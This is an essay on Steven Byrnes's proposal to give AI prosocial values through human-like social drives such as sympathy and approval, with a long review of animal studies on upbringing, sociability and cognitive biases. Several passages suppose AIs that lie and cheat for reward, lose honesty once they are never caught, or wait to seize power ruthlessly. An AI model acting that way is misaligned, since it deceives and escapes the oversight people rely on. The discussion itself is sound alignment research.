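Byrnes proposes that appropriate innate social drives and appropriate life experience would together give an AI prosocial goals and values. He calls the result a social-instinct AGI. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system that can do anything human intelligence can do. Its designers would trust it because they understood the process that produced its goals, even though they did not choose those goals directly.

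Byrnes disputes the common suggestion that engineers could leave out the drives and just raise an AI in a loving human family. He replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries, and that it certainly wouldn't work with a rock. He quotes an old blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that wants only paperclips will still want only paperclips after a childhood with loving parents, because nothing in it responds to love as a child does. Engineers would have to build that response, and Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a machine that was kind regardless of how people treated it.

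This argument concerns agents that learn from reward. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating text, which is a very different process. A language model might pick up kind behaviour from the writing of kind people without any drive to be kind, so the argument doesn't directly refute Aydin and colleagues' proposal for model raising.

The effects of even a successful upbringing may not last. Parents can shape how children behave at home, but after years in a distant city, people often find that other habits suit them better. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after it left its developers, and Byrnes expects it to settle into whatever behaviour its rewards favour in the real world. He still thinks childhood matters, because people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. An AI might also do something irreversible before its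 early lessons faded, or rewrite its own code to preserve the desires of its childhood.

In 2017 Jilk and colleagues proposed installing human-like drives first and then raising the AI in a human family. Byrnes agrees with installing the drives first. He thinks raising the AI in a loving family would probably work, but doubts it is necessary or practical. By his estimate, computer chips operate about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers ran the brain's algorithms ten thousand times less efficiently than the brain does, an AI could live through 20 years in about a week. Three thousand hours of conversation with a person would still take 125 days, so a company that insisted on it would fall behind its competitors. Several copies of the AI could instead talk to different people at once and pool what they learned. Byrnes would prefer to rely mostly on videos, perhaps with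 labels showing which characters deserve admiration.

Jilk and colleagues also suggested that an AI may need social drives to develop its cognitive abilities. If so, removing a troublesome drive could make the AI less capable. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (8 July 2026), Byrnes assumes that an AI can become powerful without these drives. He imagines that someone has already built a powerful brain-like AI that cares nothing for people and will lie and cheat for reward, and asks which rewards would make it kind. Nobody has built such an AI, so it is unclear who is right.

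### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's answer starts from two drives he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Suppose Anna likes or admires Ben. Sympathy Reward makes her feel good when she thinks he is happy and bad when she thinks he is suffering. When Ben is thinking about Anna, Approval Reward makes his good opinion of her feel good and his bad opinion hurt. If Anna sees Ben as an enemy, both effects reverse.

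| | Ben is thinking about something else | Ben is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna sees Ben as a friend** | Sympathy Reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants him to think well of her |
| **Anna sees Ben as an enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy causes trouble even between friends. Anna can relieve her discomfort at Ben's suffering by helping him, but also by looking away or persuading herself that he is doing fine, doesn't matter, or is really an enemy. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes research led by the psychologist Daryl Cameron that fits this account. People who expected empathy for a stigmatised person to be exhausting tended to dehumanise that person. The effect disappeared when the researchers suggested that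 empathy would be inspiring and rewarding.

Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever attend to suffering than that they ignore it. He thinks anxiety and love play a part, but so does Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining how compassionate they look. If he is right, this vanity helps sustain compassion, and an AI built without the vanity might ignore suffering more often.

### Honesty and status-seeking from one drive

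In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain a wide range of behaviour. People enjoy being thanked and hate being blamed, so they want to help their friends, but they also sugar-coat bad news, compete for credit and pretend not to have noticed problems. They like others to be pleased to see them, so they seek status. They follow norms because the people they admire approve of those who do, so 13-year-olds copy the 17-year-olds they admire and ignore 40-year-olds.

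Pride comes from the same source. People can get a faint version of the reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day. He thinks that over the years the habit shapes which desires people regard as part of themselves. For example, someone who loves both books and solitary walks may see the love of books as part of their character and the love of walks as mere restlessness, because their friends admire reading.

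Byrnes disagrees with writers who think that status is the real goal and everything else is a means to it. If he tells a friend some good news, her pleasure rewards him immediately, whether or not she will admire him more next year. He admits that both theories predict much the same behaviour in everyday life, but they have very different implications for a powerful AI. An AI that wanted admiration could get it by brainwashing people, but that wouldn't help an AI that took pride in being honest. Byrnes notes that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them. This is some evidence that pride is more than a way of gaining status, although such people may still hope that someone will admire them later.

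Whether an AI becomes honest or merely wants to seem honest may depend on how it learns. Byrnes distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. A man may become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine, or because he loves it himself. An AI that learned honesty by seeking one person's approval would probably learn to seem honest, because the person would react to how honest it seemed. Byrnes would rather start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which could develop into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He thinks he came to care so much about honesty this way, and admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar.

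Byrnes doesn't think ordinary helpfulness would be enough. Most people don't consider it helpful to keep telling a friend that they are wrong, so an AI that modelled itself on the usual idea of a helpful person would tend to pick up the normal human habit of flattery along with the helpfulness.

If people have a separate psychological system for following norms, engineers might be able to copy it and leave out status-seeking. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a system dedicated to learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the prevailing view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution. If she is right, engineers would have no inborn rule system to copy. Her view fits more easily with that of Byrnes, who derives norm-following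 from a general drive and experience.

### Compassion without spite

Byrnes is more optimistic about separating compassion from schadenfreude. He suspects that the brain has one group of cells for friends and another for enemies, and that each suppresses the other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. If he is right, engineers could fix an AI's setting at "friend" so that it never enjoyed anyone's suffering. They could also make its compassion stronger than any human's.

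He doesn't think sympathy and the wish for approval can be separated in the same way, because in his theory one circuit produces both in different situations. Copying the circuit would therefore copy the wish for approval along with the compassion, even if the engineers left out the cruelty. Programmers could perhaps separate them by switching off the reward whenever a person was thinking about the AI, but the AI would then lose whatever the wish for approval contributes to honesty and to respect for other people's wishes.

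Leaving out spite might also make an AI worse at sympathising. Byrnes doesn't think an AI would need spite to stand up to bullies, because it could plan ahead and sympathise with their victims. But in his theory, people sympathise partly by briefly simulating what another person feels, and an AI that lacked a major human emotion might not be able to do this properly. He suggests giving it very little spite, including spite only during training, or finding a substitute that doesn't imitate the brain.

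Spite may even help explain how people came to enforce moral rules. One reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people obey norms, but not why anyone started punishing others for harmless violations. Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary quarrels. If Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi, Alice may get angry and treat Beth as an enemy. Everyone learns that people get angry at things they dislike. Later, Carol can show a friend how much she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. An AI without spite could learn this custom from people, but if Byrnes is right, a society of such AIs might never have invented it.

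### The chance of being caught

In his July 2026 notes, Byrnes also considers whether some human virtues depend on human weaknesses. He presents the arguments as a debate between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist.

When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist concludes that honesty depends on at least a slight chance of getting caught, so nothing would stop a superintelligent AI from lying if it could invent lies that nobody would ever detect. Approval encourages people to cooperate because they have comparable power and can shame one another. People often go wrong when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others.

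The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this motive gives an AI no reason to try. The optimist also points out that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he mainly wants to live up to his image of himself as honest. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly humble, though he never had absolute power.

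If human virtue does need an occasional risk of being found out, the optimist hopes engineers can learn why and remove the need. The pessimist doubts it, seeing problems both with continuing to update an AI's gut reactions and with leaving them fixed. Suppose the AI learns to dislike dishonesty from labelled examples. If it keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually meet situations in which the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops, its understanding of the world will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes finds both options unsatisfactory, but leans towards continued learning, which is what people do.

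Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. But his own theory supports a strong argument for pessimism. If desires fade when they stop predicting reward, an AI that never got caught might lose its aversion to lying. To keep that aversion, the AI would have to go on feeling rewarded by pride through imagination alone, and Byrnes describes the imagined reward as a faint echo of the real one. Making the AI cautious wouldn't solve the problem, because a ruthless AI that was afraid of being caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

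### The assumption that others feel the same

Enjoying understanding things doesn't by itself make someone honest with other people. Byrnes used to explain the link between the two with the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people's minds are like one's own. People who love working things out assume that others do too, so they expect approval for explaining things. The same assumption can lead people to give their friends what they would enjoy themselves, rather than what the friends want.

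A highly intelligent AI would soon discover that many people don't enjoy long explanations. If its honesty depended on believing that they did, it might lose that honesty when it corrected the mistake. Byrnes now leans towards a different explanation, in which thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with each other even when a person holds no false belief. An AI could then know that a listener was bored and still feel some of the pull to share what it had learned. Byrnes thinks this effect would be more likely than a false belief to last as the AI became more intelligent, but he remains quite uncertain.

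The plan terrifies his pessimist because it relies on a convoluted chain of causes, which new technology or self-modification might break. His optimist is encouraged that studying people has revealed a method nobody would otherwise have thought of, and hopes a simpler principle lies behind it.

Byrnes also describes a way for the value to form without any mistake. A wine lover enjoys hearing someone enthuse about wine, comes to admire that person, and then wants to be the sort of person that wine enthusiasts admire. An AI that loved understanding might come to admire honest researchers in the same way. If so, assuming that others feel the same may help people become honest but not be necessary for honesty.

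### Sympathy that isn't too strong

Most people want others to be happy but wouldn't force happiness on them. Byrnes thinks an AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or even replace humanity with something that felt more pleasure. In people, Approval Reward counteracts this tendency by leading them to respect one another's wishes and take pride in behaving decently.

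The pessimist fears that an AI's sympathy would eventually override its respect for social norms. If it wanted both to maximise pleasure and to obey norms, it might gradually change the norms, perhaps unintentionally, until nobody objected to giving people heroin. The optimist answers that an AI that cared about norms would notice it was doing this and disapprove. The optimist adds that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligent AI could plan ahead.

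The optimist also argues that a suitable strength of sympathy must exist. Overwhelming sympathy leads to forced pleasure and almost none has no effect, so some strength in between should do good without overriding every other motive. The pessimist more or less accepts this but says nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle, although an actual AI could still get the balance wrong.

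The right strength of sympathy may also change as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives each option a score of *s* times the pleasure it brings a woman, plus 1 if it respects her wishes, where *s* is the strength of the AI's sympathy. Helping her in the way she asks brings 2 units of pleasure and scores 2*s* + 1. Drugging her against her will brings 10 units and scores 10*s*. The AI will help her as long as *s* is less than 1/8. If it then invents a drug that brings 1,000 units of pleasure, it will help her only if *s* is less than 1/998. A strength of sympathy that was safe in a weak AI could be dangerous in a powerful one. The problem goes away if respect for her wishes works like the veto in Balogh's test case and rules out the drug however much pleasure it would bring.

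### Intelligence and kindness

In Byrnes's theory, copying these drives needn't limit an AI's ability. Engineers could give an AI the same rewards as a person and ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain. He doesn't know whether the extra intelligence would change its motives. Among people, he sees no obvious connection between intelligence and kindness. His examples of very intelligent people include the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was a thoroughly good person as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he despises.

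Two examples can't establish much, and Byrnes acknowledges that many other factors would complicate a comparison. Even if researchers found a clear relationship among people, he would be reluctant to extend it far beyond the normal human range. Designers could predict an AI's behaviour from human behaviour if it resembled people in every respect, but a real AI would probably have no human body and no childhood in a human community. Its designers might also understand only a fifth of the relevant brain circuitry and hope it accounted for most human social behaviour. They would therefore need to know exactly how drives and experience combine to produce values. Byrnes says explaining this would take a textbook that nobody has written yet.

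Engineers may not need such a close copy of human motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to make it behave safely whenever it actually gets a chance to do something dangerous. An AI might refuse to seize power for reasons that no human would share. Engineers would then not have to copy human flaws, but the essay acknowledges that the AI might still find a harmful plan that its motives did not rule out.

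### Findings that would test the theory

Byrnes's account is a theory based on incomplete neuroscience. He says nobody has yet identified the cells that would hold the friend-or-enemy setting. He guesses that they are among hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that no one has studied, and the human ones may differ from those in rodents. Researchers also lack a detailed working model of human emotions, which he thinks would help engineers build these drives into an AI.

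If researchers found the cells in an animal, they could switch off the "enemy" group and see whether the animal still cared for its companions. If it cared less, compassion and spite would be harder to separate than Byrnes hopes.

Studies of personality could test whether the drive for approval has as many effects as Byrnes thinks. If one drive produces pride, blame-avoidance, norm-following and status-seeking, people who are unusually high in one of them should tend to be high in the others. The correlation wouldn't be perfect, because people admire different things and learn from different experiences. But if these traits varied independently, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Byrnes plans to compare his ideas with existing personality research, since he thinks many differences between people come from how strong their innate drives are.

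Psychologists could also convince enthusiasts that a listener had no interest in their subject. If the enthusiasts then lost all desire to talk about it, that would suggest the desire had depended on a false belief. If they still wanted to talk about it, Byrnes's newer explanation would look more plausible.

Engineers could test whether honesty depends on the risk of getting caught by training an artificial learner with something like Approval Reward and then removing that risk entirely. They would have to let it keep learning for a long time, because a habit of honesty might persist for a while after its cause was gone.

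## Animals raised by people, and animals that share human biases

Byrnes claims that a loving family can't make up for missing drives, based partly on attempts to raise wolves and chimpanzees. Those attempts also give some idea of which abilities and limits come from upbringing and which from the learner. Other animals, which had no human childhood, make some of the same mistakes as people, which helps narrow down where the mistakes come from.

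### Chimpanzees raised as children

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their baby son, Donald. Time's *Science* reported in 1933 that the ape expert Robert Yerkes had lent her to them when she was seven and a half months old. For nine months, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the couple treated the two infants exactly the same way and tested them for twelve hours a day, seven days a week.

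Gua picked up a good deal of human behaviour. She wore shoes, walked upright, and hugged and kissed Donald and his parents. According to Edublox, she could also eat with a spoon, drink from a glass and open doors before Donald could. According to the course text *Animal & Human Language*, the two scored the same on problem-solving tests at first, but Donald later overtook her. Gua was exceptionally good at learning by imitation, while Donald was more versatile. The Kelloggs concluded that she behaved like a human child except where her body and brain prevented it.

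Donald progressed further than Gua with the same upbringing, so her limits in problem-solving probably came from her brain rather than from anything the Kelloggs taught her. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to raise an AI, because it suggests that teachers don't pass on a fixed level of ability when they teach manners. But both pupils were far less capable than their teachers, so the experiment can't show what happens to a pupil who could surpass them.

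Many psychologists thought little of the project. York University's *Psychology 1010N* explains that they considered the importance of environment already established, and suggests that the informal setting may have put them off too. The project also studied only one chimpanzee, Gua. Young chimpanzees cling to whoever looks after them, so without a chimpanzee raised by its own mother for comparison, it is hard to say how much of Gua's affection came from her upbringing.

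Keith and Catherine Hayes, who raised a chimpanzee called Viki in the late 1940s, made a better comparison. According to Mississippi State University's *Viki Solves Stick and Tunnel Problem*, they gave many of the same problems to Viki, to children her age and to chimpanzees raised in a laboratory. Viki was weakest at speech. The Hayeses began training her voice when she was five months old, and Mississippi State University's *Viki Says "Mama"* reports that she needed another five months to produce even crude sounds reliably for a reward. She eventually learned to say four words: mama, papa, up and cup. Other researchers later had more success teaching chimpanzees sign language, so her vocal anatomy was probably part of the problem.

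Mississippi State University's *Language and Communication* quotes Keith Hayes as later saying that language was the only difference he and his wife could find between Viki and normal children. His remark can apply only to the tasks and ages they tested, and Donald's progress suggests that the gap widens as children grow. Neither couple tested whether their chimpanzee cared about people for their own sake. A hug may express affection or a wish for comfort, or it may be a habit copied from the family.

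### Wolves, dogs and tame foxes

Dogs descend from wolves, so raising both among people comes closer to isolating the effect of inborn drives. In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. People had cared for the wolves almost constantly from soon after birth, while the dogs had spent more time with their mothers and littermates. The dogs were still more attracted to people, made more eye contact with them and followed their gestures better. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control that didn't depend on people.

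This is good evidence that an inborn interest in people can change a lot without obvious changes in other abilities. It also supports Byrnes, since the extra human care didn't make the wolves as sociable as the dogs. Upbringing still matters, though. In 2022 Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues found that wolves they had raised by hand preferred a familiar person to a stranger, much as dogs raised the same way did.

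A 2015 experiment by Monique Udell is less reassuring. She gave wolves and dogs, all used to people, up to two minutes to open a puzzle box with food inside. The wolves succeeded about 80% of the time and the dogs about 5%, whether they were alone or had a person standing by. When the person encouraged them, the dogs worked at the box longer but succeeded only moderately more often.

If dogs give up because they expect people to help, their sociability has made them somewhat worse at solving problems. An AI that strongly wanted human guidance might likewise stop trying too soon. But owners also teach dogs to leave closed containers alone, and dogs' ancestors may have lost persistence for some other reason, such as living on scraps. The puppies' equal scores on memory and self-control are evidence against a general loss of ability, although neither test measures persistence.

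In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia to change the inborn temperament of farm foxes by breeding them for tameness. He and Lyudmila Trut, who later continued the work, bred each generation from the small minority that reacted best to people. They strictly limited the foxes' contact with people so that tameness would reflect breeding rather than training. After a few decades, most of the foxes were eager for human company, wagging their tails and licking people's hands.

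In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that fox kits from the tame line used human gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness. No one had selected the foxes for this skill, so it seems to have come with the change in temperament. The tame kits may have understood gestures better, or they may just have been less distracted by fear. A gesture test provides little evidence of whether the tame foxes became better or worse at solving other problems.

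In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes for decades and some animals were already friendly or had spotted coats. This undermines the popular story that breeding wild foxes for tameness alone produced spots, floppy ears and other changes. It weakens the comparison of behaviour between selected and unselected foxes less, because both groups came from farms.

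### Do social and other abilities rise together?

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and using a pointing gesture to find food. Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks the children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape scored between 33% and 36%.

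If social skill were just general intelligence applied to other people, the children should have been ahead of the chimpanzees on both kinds of task or on neither. However, the testers were human, so only the children were tested by their own species. In an article discussed by New Hampshire Public Radio, the psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue that researchers have routinely mismeasured the social intelligence of apes by testing them in completely different circumstances from the children in the comparison. This objection applies most strongly to the social tasks, where the gap was large.

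Comparing two kinds of ape avoids much of this problem. Bonobos are more cautious and tolerant than chimpanzees, which rely more on tools to get food. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) found that bonobos were better at tasks about what others think and do, while chimpanzees were better at tasks involving tools and physical causes, so the more tolerant species was not less capable across all the tasks.

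All these tasks measure abilities, so they show that social skill can vary separately from other skills, but not whether caring about others can also vary separately. The dogs and foxes are more relevant to that question because their motives changed too, but a fox that loves company may still not care how its companions are doing.

### Monkeys that won't trade

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In the best-known demonstration, people who had just received an object such as a mug demanded about twice as much to sell it as buyers would pay. Some researchers attribute the effect to a sophisticated idea of ownership or a rich sense of self. If they are right, only people would be likely to show it.

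Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, tested five capuchins, monkeys whose ancestors separated from ours more than 30 million years ago. The capuchins had already learned to trade metal tokens with people for food. Each first received 12 tokens to spend on fruit discs or pieces of cereal, and the researchers adjusted the foods until each monkey bought about equal amounts of both. Together, the five monkeys spent 30 tokens on each food.

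The researchers then gave the monkeys the food itself instead of tokens. A monkey could eat each piece or exchange it for a piece of the other food. If ownership made no difference, the monkeys should have exchanged about 30 of the 60 pieces of each food. They exchanged one fruit disc and nine pieces of cereal.

Three further experiments tested simpler explanations:

| What the monkeys had | What they could get for it | Share exchanged |
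|---|---|---|
| Fruit disc | Cereal | 1.7% |
| Cereal | Fruit disc | 15% |
| Fruit disc | A much better treat | 93.3% |
| Cereal | A much better treat | 81.7% |
| Fruit disc | Cereal and an oat | 5% |
| Cereal | Fruit disc and an oat | 21.7% |
| Almond in its shell | Shelled almond | 23.3% |

The high figures for the better treat, a piece of fruit roll-up with marshmallow, show that the monkeys understood they could exchange food. The oat made up for the effort of exchanging, and the researchers chose it because every monkey would give up a token for a single oat. The almonds controlled for impatience, since cracking a shell takes longer than exchanging the nut.

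The oat may not have been enough, because handing over food takes self-control and giving up an inedible token doesn't. The average for the almonds also obscures a large difference between the monkeys. Four exchanged at most one of their 12 nuts, and the fifth exchanged all 12. The basic effect was large and appeared in all five animals, but the evidence that impatience doesn't explain it comes from only four.

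Chimpanzees behave similarly, at least with food. In an earlier experiment by Sarah Brosnan and colleagues, most readily exchanged one toy for another, but many kept a piece of food when they could have traded it for one they liked slightly better. Children show the effect by age six. Lakshminaryanan and colleagues infer that the effect needs neither language nor an explicit idea of ownership.

Turner's argument that people must learn their biases applies only to biases that involve abstract concepts. A reluctance to let go of food in the hand needs no abstract concept, so genes could perhaps specify it directly. In people, learning might extend that reluctance to possessions such as mugs and houses. Some biases may therefore develop from simple inborn tendencies, even if Turner is right about the sunk cost fallacy.

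### The dispute over loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. M. Keith Chen and two colleagues tested capuchins for it in 2006, using the same market of tokens and traders. The monkeys made sensible choices in other respects. They bought more of a food when its price fell, and they preferred a trader who gave either one or two pieces of apple to one who always gave one.

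The monkeys then chose between two traders who were each equally likely to give one or two pieces. One showed one piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys preferred the trader who added. In another test, both traders always gave one piece, but one of them first showed two. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business*, the monkeys made 79% of their trades with the trader who showed only one.

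Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and people and rejected this interpretation. They attributed the monkeys' choices to small differences in how long the food took to arrive, as Behaviorist Book Club's *On loss aversion in capuchin monkeys* explains. A trader who removes a piece takes a moment to do it, so monkeys that wanted their apple sooner would avoid that trader without feeling any loss.

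The almond experiment suggests that impatience doesn't explain all of capuchins' behavior, but it tested the endowment effect, not these trades. Loss aversion in capuchins is therefore less well established than their reluctance to exchange food. The two findings may also have different causes, although some researchers think loss aversion produces the endowment effect.

### Framing without words

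Framing effects in people usually depend on wording, so researchers need another way to test for them in animals. The most common is to change what the animal expects. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment in which Barnaby Marsh and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one or seven pellets of food. The birds then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. These options are gains to a bird that expects one pellet and losses to a bird that expects seven. The starlings took more risks when they faced losses, as people often do.

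In 2015, Christopher Krupenye, Alexandra Rosati and Brian Hare reported a framing effect in 40 chimpanzees and bonobos. Each ape chose between peanuts and fruit. In one version, the experimenter showed one piece of fruit and half the time added another. In the other, the experimenter showed two pieces and half the time took one away. The apes chose the fruit more often when it began as one piece, although both versions gave one and a half pieces on average. The preference was strongest in males. Krupenye told Duke Today (2015) that researchers had traditionally attributed such biases to culture, upbringing or experience of financial markets, and that finding them in our closest relatives suggested much deeper roots.

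Kanngiesser and Woike (2016), in *Framing the debate on human-like framing effects in bonobos and chimpanzees*, doubt that framing effects in people and other animals have shared evolutionary roots. They treat the fruit offered to the apes as a gamble, because the number of pieces varied. On that reading, the apes took more risks when they faced gains, whereas capuchins and starlings took more when they faced losses. When other researchers tested people with the procedure used on capuchins, they found no framing effect. If both findings are right, a common inheritance is hard to defend.

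Krupenye and colleagues said they were measuring how attractive the fruit looked, not willingness to take risks. That would remove the conflict with the capuchin and starling results, but it would also make the finding less relevant to the human experiments, in which people gamble to avoid losses and play safe with gains. Disliking the sight of food being taken away is also very different from being influenced by how a choice is worded.

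### Gorillas, orangutans and a row of cups

Lacombe, Brocard and colleagues offered five orangutans and three gorillas at Basel Zoo the same kind of gamble in two ways (*Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas' and orang-utans' economic decision-making*, 2022). A safe cup always held two pieces of food. In the first version, a single risky cup sometimes held more and sometimes held nothing, and the apes had to learn the odds from experience. In the second, a larger prize was always under one of several risky cups, so the number of risky cups showed the odds.

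The apes chose a risky cup 39% of the time in the first set-up and 78% in the second. In both, they took the risk more often when the prize was larger or more likely. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the apes were rational in each set-up but that some bias shifted their choices between the two. They consider several possible biases, including framing, since seeing the large prize at the start of each trial may have made the safe cup look like a loss.

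The apes may have been choosing cups at random. Random choice would land on a risky cup in two thirds of trials with two risky cups, three quarters with three and four fifths with four. That averages 74%, close to the 78% that Lacombe and colleagues found. With only one risky cup, random choice would give 50%, and the apes did choose it half the time, even though it was certain to hold the prize and usually held more than the safe one. The researchers suspect that habit played a part here, because the gorillas favoured the cup on their left and the orangutans the cups in the middle.

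The apes can't have been choosing entirely at random, since the size of the prize and the odds affected their choices. But much of their apparent taste for risk may reflect how many risky cups there were. With eight animals and several possible causes for their choices, this experiment adds little evidence that great apes share a particular human bias.

### A bias that capuchins lack

People tend to enjoy wine more when they believe it is expensive, even if the price is made up. Catapano, Buttrick and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the same colony of capuchins (*Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, 2014). They taught the monkeys that a token bought three pieces of one food but only one piece of another. Later they offered one piece of each for free, to see whether the monkeys had come to prefer the more expensive food.

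The monkeys had not learned to prefer expensive goods. In the second of four experiments, which used coloured gelatin, eight monkeys chose the expensive colour 53% of the time, little different from chance. When they had to pay, they bought the cheaper gelatin 81% of the time, so they understood the prices. The third experiment used identical pieces of cereal under different brand symbols, so taste couldn't affect the results. The four monkeys that finished it chose the expensive brand between 48% and 53% of the time. In the fourth, two of the six monkeys preferred the cheap brand.

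Samples this small could miss a weak effect. The monkeys also got more of the cheap food than the expensive food during training, which may have made the cheap food more familiar and hidden a preference for the expensive food. Still, four experiments with different foods found no sign of the human pattern. Catapano and colleagues knew of no other bias that researchers had looked for in non-human primates and failed to find.

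The proposed explanation is that people learn from real markets that expensive things are often better, then apply that lesson where it doesn't hold. The monkeys' market had no link between price and quality. If this is right, the bias comes from people's experience, and an AI could pick it up from human writing about wine without learning any human value. Someone could also teach an AI to be kind without teaching it anything about prices.

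### Biases that come from wanting things

Some of these errors may come from the emotions that accompany wanting something. Rosati and Hare (2013), in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, let 23 chimpanzees and 15 bonobos choose between one piece of food now and three pieces later. With a one-minute delay, chimpanzees chose to wait 64% of the time and bonobos 55%. The researchers counted how many of three signs of distress an ape showed after each choice: whimpering or screaming, scratching, and banging on the bars. The apes showed an average of 0.61 signs while waiting and 0.21 after taking the immediate food.

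The apes chose to wait and then disliked waiting. Rosati and Hare suggest that such feelings may help to produce each species' preferences, as disappointment and regret do in people. But they measured distress after the choice, so the distress may have resulted from the choice rather than caused it. If feelings do produce some biases, engineers who gave an AI something like human disappointment could also give it a human dislike of losses.

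Rats provide an example of a bias that seems to come from the learning process itself. *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which a rat can choose a small amount of food for certain or a larger amount that often fails to arrive. If the large reward is five times the small one, it is worth choosing only if it arrives more than 20% of the time. At 10%, it yields half as much food on average as the small reward. Rats can go on choosing it anyway, particularly if the same flash of light accompanies both wins and losses. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the flash becomes rewarding in itself because it sometimes comes with food, and compare it to the spinning ball in roulette.

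Nobody taught the rats to gamble, and they hadn't learned human values. An artificial learner that came to value signals of reward in the same way might also gamble, even if its designers copied nothing else from people.

### How far the animal evidence reaches

Nobody has taught capuchins morality or what belongs to whom. If they show the endowment effect, learning human values can't be necessary for it. This holds whether people and monkeys inherited the bias from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, because either way the monkeys would have it without learning human values.

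It is harder to be sure that other animals lack every relevant value. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025) examines a possible forerunner of fairness, although a meta-analysis of 18 species found no evidence that animals object to getting less than others. If some apes do have a sense of fairness, finding a bias in them can't show that the bias is independent of that sense. The capuchins' refusal to exchange food is easier to interpret because no other monkey was involved and neither choice was fairer.

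Monkeys share some human biases without learning values from people, but such learning could still cause bias. It could strengthen a bias that monkeys already have, or add new ones that monkeys can't have because they don't use language, admire celebrities or follow rules for their own sake. Comparing the size of the effects in monkeys and people can't settle whether it does, because a monkey's refusal to exchange cereal and a person's price for a mug are not measured on the same scale.

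For an engineer, where a shared bias comes from matters more than how old it is. If the reluctance to give things up comes from primate reward circuits, raising an AI like a child wouldn't necessarily reproduce it, but copying those circuits in detail might. Byrnes wants to copy only the social drives. That could leave the bias out if the circuits that make a monkey hold on to its cereal are separate from the ones that make it care for its young, but nobody has shown that they are.

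## What learning from others costs: copying and rule-following in people, apes and monkeys

Some errors might come from learning human values, although the capuchins' reluctance to trade their food can't. Children learn how to greet people, behave at meals and take part in ceremonies largely by watching adults and copying them, often without hearing a reason. A child who copied only the actions with an obvious purpose would never learn to clink glasses before drinking. If faithful copying also makes people waste effort on pointless steps, an AI that learned norms by copying might do the same.

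### A clear box and an opaque one

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one had clear walls and the other had opaque walls. Each had one hole in the top, under a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. A tube behind the front hole held a reward. The top hole led only to a barrier, so nothing done there could help get the reward.

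The demonstrator tapped the bolt, removed it and poked a metal rod into the top hole, then opened the door and used the rod to pull out the reward. The learners were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and children aged three and four. Each chimpanzee watched three demonstrations before its first turn and one more before each of its next two turns. It then repeated this procedure with the other box.

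With the opaque box, the chimpanzees copied the useless steps along with the useful ones, which makes sense for a learner who can't tell which steps matter. With the clear box, they could see the rod hitting the barrier, and they ignored the top and went for the door. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes, even though they could see inside the clear one. Psychologists call this overimitation, which means copying steps that visibly do nothing towards the goal.

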